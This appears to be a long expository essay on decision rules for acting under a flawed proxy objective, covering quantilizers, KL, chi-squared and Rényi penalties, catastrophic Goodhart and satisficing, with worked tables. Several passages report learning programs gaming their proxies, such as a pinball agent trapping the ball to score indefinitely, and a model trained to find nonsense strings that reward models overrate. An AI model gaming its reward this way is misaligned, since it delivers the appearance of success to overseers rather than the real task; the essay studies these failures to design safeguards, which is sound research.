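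People also randomize when they know all the odds. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the same question came three times in a row, and the students knew it would, 71% still did. Almost all of these changes occurred in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. At least once, 29% paid a small fee to let a coin decide, which nobody who maximizes expected utility would do. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation in answers and found that the difficulty of the task did not explain it.

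*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models people who randomize on purpose. In one version, a person is unsure of their own tastes, and therefore of their true objective. They judge each option by the taste that values it least. Here is a simplified example, with values in euros.

| Holiday | Value under taste 1 | Value under taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 900 | 300 |
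| City | 400 | 800 |
| Seaside | 500 | 500 |

The best single choice is the seaside, which guarantees 500, but going to the mountains with probability 0.4 and to the city with probability 0.6 has an expected value of 600 under either taste. If the city trip sells out, the person should choose the seaside, so the probability of going to the mountains falls from 0.4 to zero. Moods that change at random can't produce this drop, because under them removing one option never makes another less likely. The commitment problem remains, since a person who draws the mountains will notice that the seaside guarantees more.

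Agranov and Ortoleva's survey of the experiments, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), adds evidence from real decisions. In a German university admissions system that used one of several submitted rankings at random, 14% of applicants submitted contradictory rankings with no strategic reason to do so. In a field experiment by Steven Levitt, people facing difficult decisions tended to follow a coin toss. The survey also reports early results in which people who liked randomizing over gains disliked it over losses.

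## What does a random draw from the top of a trusted distribution guarantee?

Unlike the ship's captain and the town council, a designer with thousands of possible actions and a single proxy usually can't list everything that might go wrong. The designer may know only that the proxy is roughly right, on average, for the actions people ordinarily take, and that it could be badly wrong about some of them. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives a guarantee based on that knowledge alone. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's 2016 paper, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

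The designer of a quantilizer supplies a proxy score s(a) for each action, a base distribution b(a) that gives the ordinary probability of each action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. Rank the actions by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, add up the base probabilities until they reach q. If the last action takes the total past q, count only the part of its probability that is needed.
3. Divide the counted probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1.
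4. Draw an action with these probabilities.

In Gans's chatbot example, the proxy ranks the bad answer C (true value 0.4, base probability 0.02) just above the best answer A (true value 0.9, base probability 0.49). With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from all of C's 0.02 and 0.08 of A's probability, so it returns C with probability 0.2 and A with probability 0.8. The expected true value is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. With q = 0.5 it is 0.88, close to A's 0.9. With q = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns C, as the maximizer does.

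At q = 1 the rule samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution can produce. A designer who can sample from the base distribution doesn't need to know the probabilities. For q = 0.1, the designer can draw 1,000 candidates, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. When q is very small, this takes many more samples.

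### Three results

The hidden cost c(a) is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value of action a. For now, assume it is never negative. Let k be its mean under the base distribution, k = Σ b(a) c(a). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls the base distribution a k-adequate demonstration if its mean hidden cost is at most k. The idea is that a designer may forget to write a requirement into the proxy, but people who do the task well will respect the requirement anyway.

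Taylor's cost bound follows from step 3. No action's probability δ(a) under the quantilizer is more than b(a)/q, so

Σ δ(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a) c(a) = k/q.

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, or why.

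A rule with a larger maximum density ratio always has a worse cost bound, whichever actions it favours. Let r be a rule's largest density ratio, the largest value of δ(a)/b(a), and suppose the whole hidden cost falls on the action with that ratio. For the mean under the base distribution to be k, that action must have a hidden cost of k/b(a), so the rule's expected hidden cost is δ(a) × k/b(a) = rk. If a rule ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, it has no bound, because that action could have any hidden cost without affecting k.

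Among all rules with δ(a) ≤ b(a)/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other rule gives some action less than its limit while giving probability to a lower-scoring one, so shifting probability from the lower-scoring action to the higher-scoring one would raise the expected score.

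### A game over a hundred actions

These results solve a game like Wald's, in which the chooser picks the probabilities δ(a) and an opponent then spreads hidden costs over the actions in any way that keeps their mean under the base distribution at k or below. The opponent does the most damage by putting everything on the action with the largest density ratio, so a rule guarantees

Σ δ(a) s(a) − rk.

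For any given r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r has the highest first term. The best rule is therefore always a quantilizer, and the chooser only has to find the q that maximizes

(mean proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions with proxy scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and the mean hidden cost is 0.05. The hidden costs add up to 5, and the opponent can put all 5 on one action, so every deterministic choice guarantees at most 1 − 5 = −4.

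| Draw from | Mean proxy score | Worst expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top action only | 1.00 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| The top 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| The top 10 | 0.955 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| The top 20 | 0.905 | 0.25 | 0.655 |
| The top 32 | 0.845 | 0.156 | 0.689 |
| The top 50 | 0.755 | 0.10 | 0.655 |
| All 100 | 0.505 | 0.05 | 0.455 |

The guarantee here comes from the randomizing itself, unlike in the chatbot example. But as with the captain's routes, it holds only before the draw. If the draw picks the action that scores 0.80, that action's worst case is −4.20.

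Now suppose the opponent moves first and reveals the costs. The opponent does best by lowering all the highest values to one level, because the chooser would avoid any single action that carried all 5. Lowering each of the top 32 actions to a true value of 0.68875 uses exactly 5, with a cost of about 0.311 on the top action and almost nothing on the 32nd. The chooser then gets at most 0.68875, which is also what the draw from the top 32 guarantees.

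### How large should the top fraction be?

Adding an action to the draw spreads the hidden cost more thinly but lowers the mean proxy score. The guarantee rises as long as the added action's score is higher than the current guarantee. The top 31 actions guarantee 0.6887, so adding the next action, which scores 0.69, raises the guarantee. Adding the one after that, which scores 0.68, would lower it.

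If the scores are evenly spaced over a range h, the mean score of the top fraction q is about hq/2 below the maximum. Minimizing hq/2 + k/q gives

q = √(2k/h), or q = 1 if this is more than 1.

With h = 1 and k = 0.05, q is about 0.316. If the proxy were four times as steep, with scores running up to 4, q would halve to about 0.16, because each step down the ranking would lower the proxy score by more. A larger hidden cost would increase q.

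| Mean hidden cost | Best draw | Its guarantee | Guarantee of maximizing | Guarantee of imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Top 3 | 0.973 | 0.95 | 0.5045 |
| 0.005 | Top 10 | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | Top 32 | 0.689 | −4 | 0.455 |
| 0.2 | Top 63 | 0.373 | −19 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | All 100 | 0.005 | −49 | 0.005 |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) doubts that quantilizers' protection is worth the lost performance, because the rule restricts all of an agent's planning, even where the proxy is fine. In the example, if the proxy is exactly right, drawing from the top 32 yields 0.845 instead of 1.00. The loss is much smaller when the designer can be confident that k is small. With k = 0.0005, drawing from the top 3 loses only 0.01.

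That confidence is hard to justify, though. If one action in a hundred carries all the hidden cost, a designer who checks 20 randomly drawn actions will miss it about 82% of the time and may conclude that the proxy is perfect. A moderate error in k does little harm. If k is really 0.1, the draw from the top 32 still guarantees 0.53, compared with 0.56 for the best draw for that k. But if k is really 0.5, the same draw from the top 32 guarantees −0.72.

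### When the proxy can also be too low

So far we have assumed that the proxy only overstates true values. Carey asks what happens when it can also understate them, so that some actions have hidden gains. The mean hidden cost k is then losses minus gains, so a small k no longer means that losses are small. Large gains among actions that the quantilizer never takes may offset large losses among the high-scoring actions that it does take.

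Here are the guarantees for the hundred actions under different limits on any one action's hidden loss or gain. The mean hidden loss, net of hidden gains, is still at most 0.05.

| Largest hidden loss | Largest hidden gain | Maximizing | Top 32 | Imitating | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | −4 | 0.689 | 0.455 | Top 32 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | −8.95 | 0.583 | 0.455 | Top 45 (0.608) |
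| 0.3 | Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.545 | 0.455 | Maximizing |
| 5 | Unlimited | −4 | −4.155 | 0.455 | Imitating |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | No bound | No bound | 0.455 | Imitating |

If gains are at most g, the best rule is still a quantilizer. It guarantees the mean proxy score of the top fraction q, minus (k + g)/q, plus g. The chooser should pick q as if the mean hidden loss were k + g rather than k, which makes the draw wider.

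If losses are limited but gains are not, quantilizing loses its advantage. The opponent can put the largest possible loss on every action in the draw and offset those losses with an enormous gain on an action outside it. Since every action in the draw then has the same hidden loss, the chooser does at least as well by taking the one with the highest proxy score. Imitating is better when the possible loss is large, because it is the only rule sure to receive its full share of the gains. According to Carey's theorem, no rule can beat either imitating or maximizing in this case. This is too strong, since one of the two usually beats the other, but the proof does show that no rule beats the better of them.

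Maximizing can be the better choice when hidden losses are limited, even if there are no hidden gains, so a quantilizer is of little use to someone who can rule out disasters. If no action could have a hidden loss above 0.3, for example, the top action would guarantee 0.70, slightly more than the draw from the top 32.

If losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution keeps expected loss bounded. Any other rule takes some action more often than the base distribution does, and another less often. The opponent can assign a loss to the first action and a gain to the second, in proportions that leave the base distribution's mean unchanged. Scaling up both by the same factor then raises the rule's expected loss without limit, while the mean stays the same.

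A designer's main judgement is which of these cases applies. Errors that only overstate value are plausible for a narrow task in which the proxy counts the benefits but leaves out some harms. They are less plausible for decisions with far-reaching consequences. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value. People's ordinary choices may do a great deal of unintended good and harm that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could then multiply the harm by up to 1/q without preserving the good.

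### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, treating each policy as one action so that the theory for single choices applied. Each task had a proxy that a learning program could exploit.

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach a finish line quickly. The proxy rewards being far to the right, and the program that maximized it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
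- In Hopper, a one-legged robot must move forward without falling. The proxy rewards leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the designer dislikes one trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers where it scores indefinitely. The maximizer used the trick.

People played each game hundreds or thousands of times to provide the base distribution. Carey then trained imitators on all the recorded games and quantilizers on the games with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of games also did much better than the imitator, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators.

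This is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the proxy can never understate the true value. Carey notes that the programs saw only a sample from the base distribution and only approximated the quantilizer. A smaller q also leaves fewer examples to learn from. The top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games contained only 38. Staying close to human play avoided these exploits, but with five training runs per setting, the results are weak evidence that quantilizing works better than plain imitation. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

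Carey also warns against adding a bonus for human-like actions to the proxy and then maximizing the total. This picks a single action, so in the hundred-action example it guarantees no more than −4, however large the bonus. When actions vary continuously, each has a base probability of zero and the possible loss is unlimited. Penalties that keep the rule random avoid this problem, and how well they work depends on the kind of error expected.

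### Where the costly actions lie

The guarantee assumes an opponent who places costs as harmfully as possible. In practice, a quantilizer's performance depends on how common costly actions are among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a shop's software picks one of 1,000 equally likely plans to raise sales. Ordinary plans score 5 and good plans score 8, and both are worth what they score. Fraudulent plans score 10 but have a hidden cost of 100, so their true value is −90. The table shows the expected true value for two mixes of plans.

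| q | 900 ordinary, 99 good, 1 fraudulent | 900 ordinary, 50 good, 50 fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | −4.2 |
| 0.1 | 7.02 | −41 |
| 0.01 | −1.8 | −90 |
| 0.001 | −90 | −90 |

With one fraudulent plan, a quantilizer does well at intermediate values of q, where good plans greatly outnumber the fraudulent one. If q is too large, the draw is too likely to pick a mediocre plan, and if q is too small, it is too likely to pick the fraudulent one. With 50 fraudulent plans, no q below 1 helps, because a high-scoring plan is as likely to be fraudulent as good. The shop then needs a better proxy.

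Another design draws from all the plans that score within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes mediocre plans automatically but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. Drawing from plans within 10% of the top score would always select the fraudulent plan, since the good plans fall 20% short.

It may be easier to change the task so that safe plans can also reach the top score. If the shop caps the score at 8, the fraudulent plan ties with the 99 good ones. A quantilizer that divides probability among tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities then gets 7.02 for every q up to 0.1. Similarly, a machine told to make one paperclip, with wire and pliers within reach, would have many harmless ways to reach the top score. These examples don't show whether such a cap is enough without the random draw.

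The shop could also discard the highest-scoring plan and draw from the next 99, which would yield 8. That makes sense if extreme scores are themselves suspicious. There is no reason to do it in Taylor's game, because the opponent can put the cost on any action, and every action fully inside the draw has the same density ratio. Dropping the top-scoring actions would only lower the mean proxy score.

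### Choosing the base distribution

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's hidden harm, so a poor base distribution makes it worthless. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. If a system is told to reduce cancer deaths, giving people another fatal illness might score well, but hardly anyone would do that. If a person would choose some disastrous action once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would choose it at most once in a million.

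The same reasoning applies to the common worry that a system designed to settle for good enough results might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer can do so at most 1/q times as often as the people whose behavior forms its base distribution. This bound is reassuring only if those people would rarely build one. If they usually hand a task over to powerful optimizing software, the base distribution already contains the danger.

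With a uniform distribution, which treats all options as equally likely, the designer doesn't have to model people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers of this kind among the decision rules it analyses. But a uniform distribution contains no information about which actions are normal or safe. If 90 of the 100 best plans involve taking control of someone else's computers, a quantilizer that draws from those 100 will do so 90% of the time. The result also depends on how the designer lists the options, because splitting one plan into ten slightly different versions makes it ten times as likely.

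A very accurate model of a person might predict almost with certainty what they will do, which leaves little to choose from. A less accurate model gives a wider spread, but some of that spread comes from the model's inaccuracy rather than from what people would sensibly do. The designer could instead predict what the person would do after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options. This produces some variety, though a change that seems irrelevant may sometimes make the person's choice worse.

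A language model trained on human writing could serve as the base distribution. Carey observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that such a model can already be seen as a quantilizer, because a prompt restricts it to the part of human writing that begins that way. The effective q is then the probability that a person would have written the prompt. For a prompt that would turn up once in a million texts, the cost bound is a million times the mean hidden cost of ordinary human writing, which is too weak to guarantee much.

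## Which softened rule suits which kind of error?

A limit on how far a rule departs from the base distribution may give a strong guarantee against one kind of error and none against another. A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio protects against a proxy whose overstatements are small on average. Developers of AI systems more often penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which rises much more slowly than the density ratio when a rule makes a rare action common.

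### Three limits and three bounds

As before, b(a) and δ(a) are the probabilities of action a under the base distribution and the rule. The error c(a) is the hidden cost, which may now be negative. The density ratio is ρ(a) = δ(a)/b(a). The rule's expected error is Σ b(a) ρ(a) c(a), which is large only if actions with large errors also have large ratios.

The simplest limit is the quantilizer's cap r on every ratio. If the error is never negative and has a mean of k under the base distribution, this cap keeps the expected error to at most rk. If the error can be negative, k must be the mean with understatements counted as zero.

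The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1, χ² = Σ b(ρ − 1)². Since ρ − 1 averages zero under the base distribution,

Σ δc − k = Σ b(ρ − 1)(c − k) ≤ σ√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the base distribution. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product never exceeds the product of the root mean squares.

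The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio under the rule, KL = Σ δ log ρ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For any positive number η,

Σ δc ≤ (KL + log Σ b exp(ηc)) / η.

The proof starts from the inequality Σ b exp(ηc) ≥ Σ δ exp(ηc − log ρ). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Σ b exp(ηc) ≥ η Σ δc − KL, and rearranging gives the bound. The bound comes from a formula of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best choice of η gives k + σ√(2KL).

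| Limit on the rule | What must be small under the base distribution | Bound on expected error | Weight on each action, times its base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most r | Mean overstatement k | rk | Equal above a threshold (quantilizer) |
| Chi-squared divergence | Standard deviation σ | k + σ√χ² | Score minus a threshold, or zero |
| KL divergence | Average of exp(ηc) | (KL + log of that average) / η | exp(score/λ) (softmax) |

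The last column shows the rule with the highest expected proxy score within each limit. For KL, let Z = Σ b exp(s/λ), where s is the proxy score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and let π be the softmax rule π(a) = b(a) exp(s(a)/λ)/Z. Substituting π into the definition of KL gives, for any rule δ,

Σ δs − λ KL(δ, b) = λ log Z − λ KL(δ, π).

Only the last term depends on δ, and it reaches its minimum of zero when δ = π. A KL penalty therefore gives the same exponential weights as the tuning in Gans's chatbot example. Under a chi-squared penalty, the added penalty for raising an action's probability grows in proportion to its current ratio, so the best ratio is zero below a threshold score and rises linearly with the score above it.

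The three limits all use Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order α. The Rényi divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and is the logarithm of the largest density ratio at infinite order. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weights for any order above 1, which are (s − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1) above a threshold t. As α grows, this power shrinks towards zero and the weights approach the equal weights of a quantilizer.

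### The same hundred actions, three opponents

The earlier game has 100 equally likely actions, with proxy scores from 0.01 to 1.00, and an opponent who can place hidden penalties that add up to 5. The next table covers that game and two others, with each rule tuned as well as possible for each opponent.

| What limits the opponent's errors | Quantilizer | Linear weights | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
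| Never negative, mean of 0.05 | 0.689 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mean of zero, standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.566 |
| Average of exp(5c) at most 1 | 0.622 | 0.664 | 0.682 |

Each rule does better in the game whose limit matches its own. In the first game, the best softmax (λ = 0.26) gives the top action a probability of 3.9%, so the opponent puts the whole cost there and the softmax loses 0.19. The quantilizer gives each of its 32 actions 3.1% and loses 0.16. It also has a higher mean proxy score, 0.845 against 0.77, because the softmax still gives some probability to actions near the bottom.

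The gaps in the second game are small, so a designer who knows only the size of a typical error loses little by choosing the wrong rule. The choice matters more when one action may have a very large error.

### The opponent behind a KL penalty

A softmax rule guards against errors c for which the average of exp(c/λ) under the base distribution is at most 1. The logarithm of that average is then at most zero, so setting η = 1/λ in the KL bound shows that the expected error is at most λKL. The expected true value is therefore at least Σ δs − λKL, which is the quantity the softmax maximizes. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set of errors and shows that the most damaging one is c = λ log ρ.

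This worst error gives every action the same true value, so the chooser is indifferent among them, as players are at the equilibrium of a game. In the third game, where λ = 0.2, the opponent sets the value of all hundred actions to 0.682, lowering the top one from 1.00 and raising the bottom one from 0.01.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy trained with any convex penalty is also optimal for some worst-case reward without the penalty. We can conclude little about a softmax from this alone, because every policy is optimal when all actions are equally good. The softmax is distinctive because of its guarantee against the other errors in the set.

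A common choice in reinforcement learning is a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, which leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that such policies are robust to a set of changed rewards that depends on the policy. In one experiment, a robot arm trained with the bonus pushed a puck to its goal by many routes. When they added an obstacle, the arm often pushed the puck around it, while a standard policy that had learned a single route almost always hit the obstacle.

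According to Brekelmans and colleagues, using entropy to describe the set of rewards that entropy-regularized policies are robust to makes the policies seem not to be robust even to the reward they trained on. The entropy bonus raises the objective, so the "guaranteed" value can exceed what the policy earns under the original reward. The KL version subtracts a penalty instead, so the guaranteed value no longer exceeds those earnings, and the policy stays the same.

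The larger problem is that real errors may lie outside the set. An error of 5 on one of the hundred actions would contribute 0.01 × exp(25), or about 720 million, to an average that must not exceed 1. The largest error the set allows on a single action is 0.92. Every error in the set also has a mean of at most zero under the base distribution, so the proxy must understate value at least as much as it overstates it. A proxy whose only flaw is leaving out some harms never understates value, so its error lies outside the set.

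A designer can also start from the errors and derive the penalty from them. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that guarding against a chosen set of reward errors is equivalent to adding a penalty whose form depends on that set. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that an entropy bonus can reproduce the most robust policy for any set of rewards, if the designer replaces the score with the logarithm of that policy's probabilities. The designer has to find the robust policy first, so this doesn't save any work.

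### One rare, enormous error

Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and the proxy overstates its value by 10,000. Under the base distribution it adds only 0.01 to the expected error. If a rule raises its probability to 1%, shrinking all the others in proportion, it adds 100. The KL divergence of this change is

0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.000001 × 10,000² = 100. Limiting the divergence to 1 would have kept the increase in expected error to at most 10, because the error's standard deviation is 10. Capping the density ratio at 10 would have kept the action's probability to at most one in 100,000 and the expected error to at most 0.1.

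KL divergence is lower for the more dangerous of these rules. A draw from the top tenth of the base distribution has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is 28 times that of the change that added 100. The dangerous rule has a low KL because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio under the rule, and the rule behaves normally 99% of the time. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a change of 0.08 nats could have added only about 4.

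An error of 10,000 on an action that the rule chooses 1% of the time can arise in two ways. The action may be a disaster that the proxy scores as ordinary, in which case the rule loses about 100 in expected true value. Or the action may be ordinary but have an inflated proxy score. Choosing it then does little harm, but it raises the expected proxy score by about 100 without a matching gain in true value.

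A KL-penalized rule gives more probability to the action with the inflated score. If other scores are near zero, the softmax gives this action a probability of about one half at λ = 724, and more at any smaller λ. But at λ = 724, a difference of one point between two ordinary actions changes their relative odds by only 0.14%. A penalty strong enough to make the inflated action unlikely therefore also removes almost all the influence of ordinary differences in proxy score.

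### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. If the proxy's scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit.

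The proof raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a fixed c, and then lets t grow. Those scores contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Suppose the chance of exceeding t is initially 1/t² and c is 100. Raising the chance of exceeding 10,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.13 nats, while raising the chance of exceeding a million to 0.01% requires less than 0.002 nats. In both cases, the scores above t contribute at least 100 to the average. A tail like this has infinite variance, so the chi-squared bound also gives no guarantee, which leaves the cap as the only one of the three limits that does.

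If the true value is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy must have almost the same expected true value. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of an enormous proxy score and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Capping the scores would rule them out but can distort the objective. For example, a trading program with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

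A density-ratio cap limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, but it cannot make the proxy informative. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that accepts any action scoring above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves as q shrinks. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

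Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are also independent of the true value V. The softmax weight on an action with error X is exp((V + X)/λ) = exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). If X is independent of V and the average of exp(X/λ) is finite, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The expected true value is then the same as if the proxy were perfect, so it keeps rising as the penalty λ weakens.

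Independence matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a bell curve, but the proxy is noisy only for actions of middling value and exact for the rest. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the actions above it are middling ones with lucky noise. Their expected true value levels off at the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above the average, instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at the average itself, but actions at the top of the range need the least luck to pass the threshold.)

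To see which case applies to chatbots, Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot-written texts scores that roughly followed a bell curve. The evidence was ambiguous for 30,000 strings of random tokens, the units of text that a language model works with. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

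These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and errors can occasionally be heavy-tailed even when scores are light-tailed. Other researchers had found that strong optimization against reward models lowers true value, which could not be explained by light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of current chatbot training.

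### Do stronger penalties work better?

Two papers argue for replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty or using both. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note that developers fit reward models to judgements of a base model's answers, so the mean squared error is small on those answers. The chi-squared bound shows how much of that accuracy carries over to a tuned model. They also compare the largest density ratios each penalty allows. If rewards span a range of 10λ, a KL penalty allows ratios up to exp(10), about 22,000. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength keeps them to roughly 11.

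Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true objective have a correlation r under the base policy. Measure each in standard deviations from its base average. The proxy then equals r times the true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives

gain in true value ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

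In Gans's chatbot example, r is 0.88. A draw from the top half of the base distribution has a true value of 0.88, and the formula guarantees at least 0.83. The formula guarantees only 0.37 for the proxy maximizer, whose true value is 0.4. The maximizer's guarantee is so much lower because its χ² is 49, compared with about 1 for the draw.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five simulated tasks. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each penalty; higher is better. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stands in for the true objective.

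| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Either penalty is far better than none. Chi-squared does better on four of the five tasks, but mostly by small margins. These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not identify. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared works well over a wider range of strengths, which would help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one.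 Training the reward model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers made the penalty unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested the heavy-tailed case. They trained a small language model on a reward model's scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the scores' order but makes extreme values much larger. A stronger reward model that was not used in training then scored the outputs. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as training moved the language model away from its starting point, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they rose and levelled off.

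In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose on their own. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with arbitrary strings of tokens, and some nonsensical strings received extremely high scores. Scores from an outside reward model again rose and then fell under KL, but levelled off at orders 2 and 4. This makes the measurements by Kwa and colleagues less reassuring, since a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still produce extreme scores once a policy learns to exploit it.

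Both experiments gave every penalty the same coefficient. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so higher orders penalized any given departure at least as heavily as lower orders did. Part of their advantage may therefore come from stronger restraint rather than a better-shaped penalty, and a comparison with stronger KL penalties would help separate these explanations. The accompanying theorem limits how far the proxy score can rise but does not guarantee that the true value rises with it.

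### Bounded errors that ordinary samples miss

Even a small, bounded error can make a softmax rule fail if it falls on rare answers. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with one good answer and many bad ones. Suppose 100 bad answers together have a base probability of 1%. Each has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 1, while the good answer has 0 for both. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.04, yet a softmax with λ = 0.2 gives a bad answer 60% of the time.

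Their remedy is to repair the proxy before optimizing it, by having experts label a limited number of answers. Labeling the base model's usual output is an inefficient way to do this. If each label corrects the proxy only for the answer it covers, their theorem implies that after 7,000 labels there is a 95% probability that the softmax would still give a bad answer at least 15% of the time.

They instead draw answers from an "envelope" distribution, which favours any answer that a tuned model might produce often under some plausible version of the true objective. About 1,540 labels would then find all 100 bad answers with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and chatbot flattery, repairs based on envelope samples reduced exploitation of the proxy, while repairs based on ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true objective lies within a set distance of the proxy,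 which a designer usually cannot verify.

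## Does accepting a good-enough option protect against a bad proxy?

Quantilizers and KL penalties need a trusted base distribution. Satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed and named in the 1950s, seems simpler because it only requires accepting an option that scores well enough and stopping there. A satisficer does not have to push the proxy to its extreme, but the rule allows it to.

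### Simon's stopping rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that people cannot do the calculations that economic theory assumes, because they don't know all their options or what each would lead to. One of his examples is a person selling a house who must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it.

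A seller who knows how offers vary can calculate the best threshold. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and he must sell the house within three days. On the last day he has to take whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. Waiting until the second day therefore brings in $16,250 on average, so that is the threshold for the first day. Simon's seller doesn't know how offers vary, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

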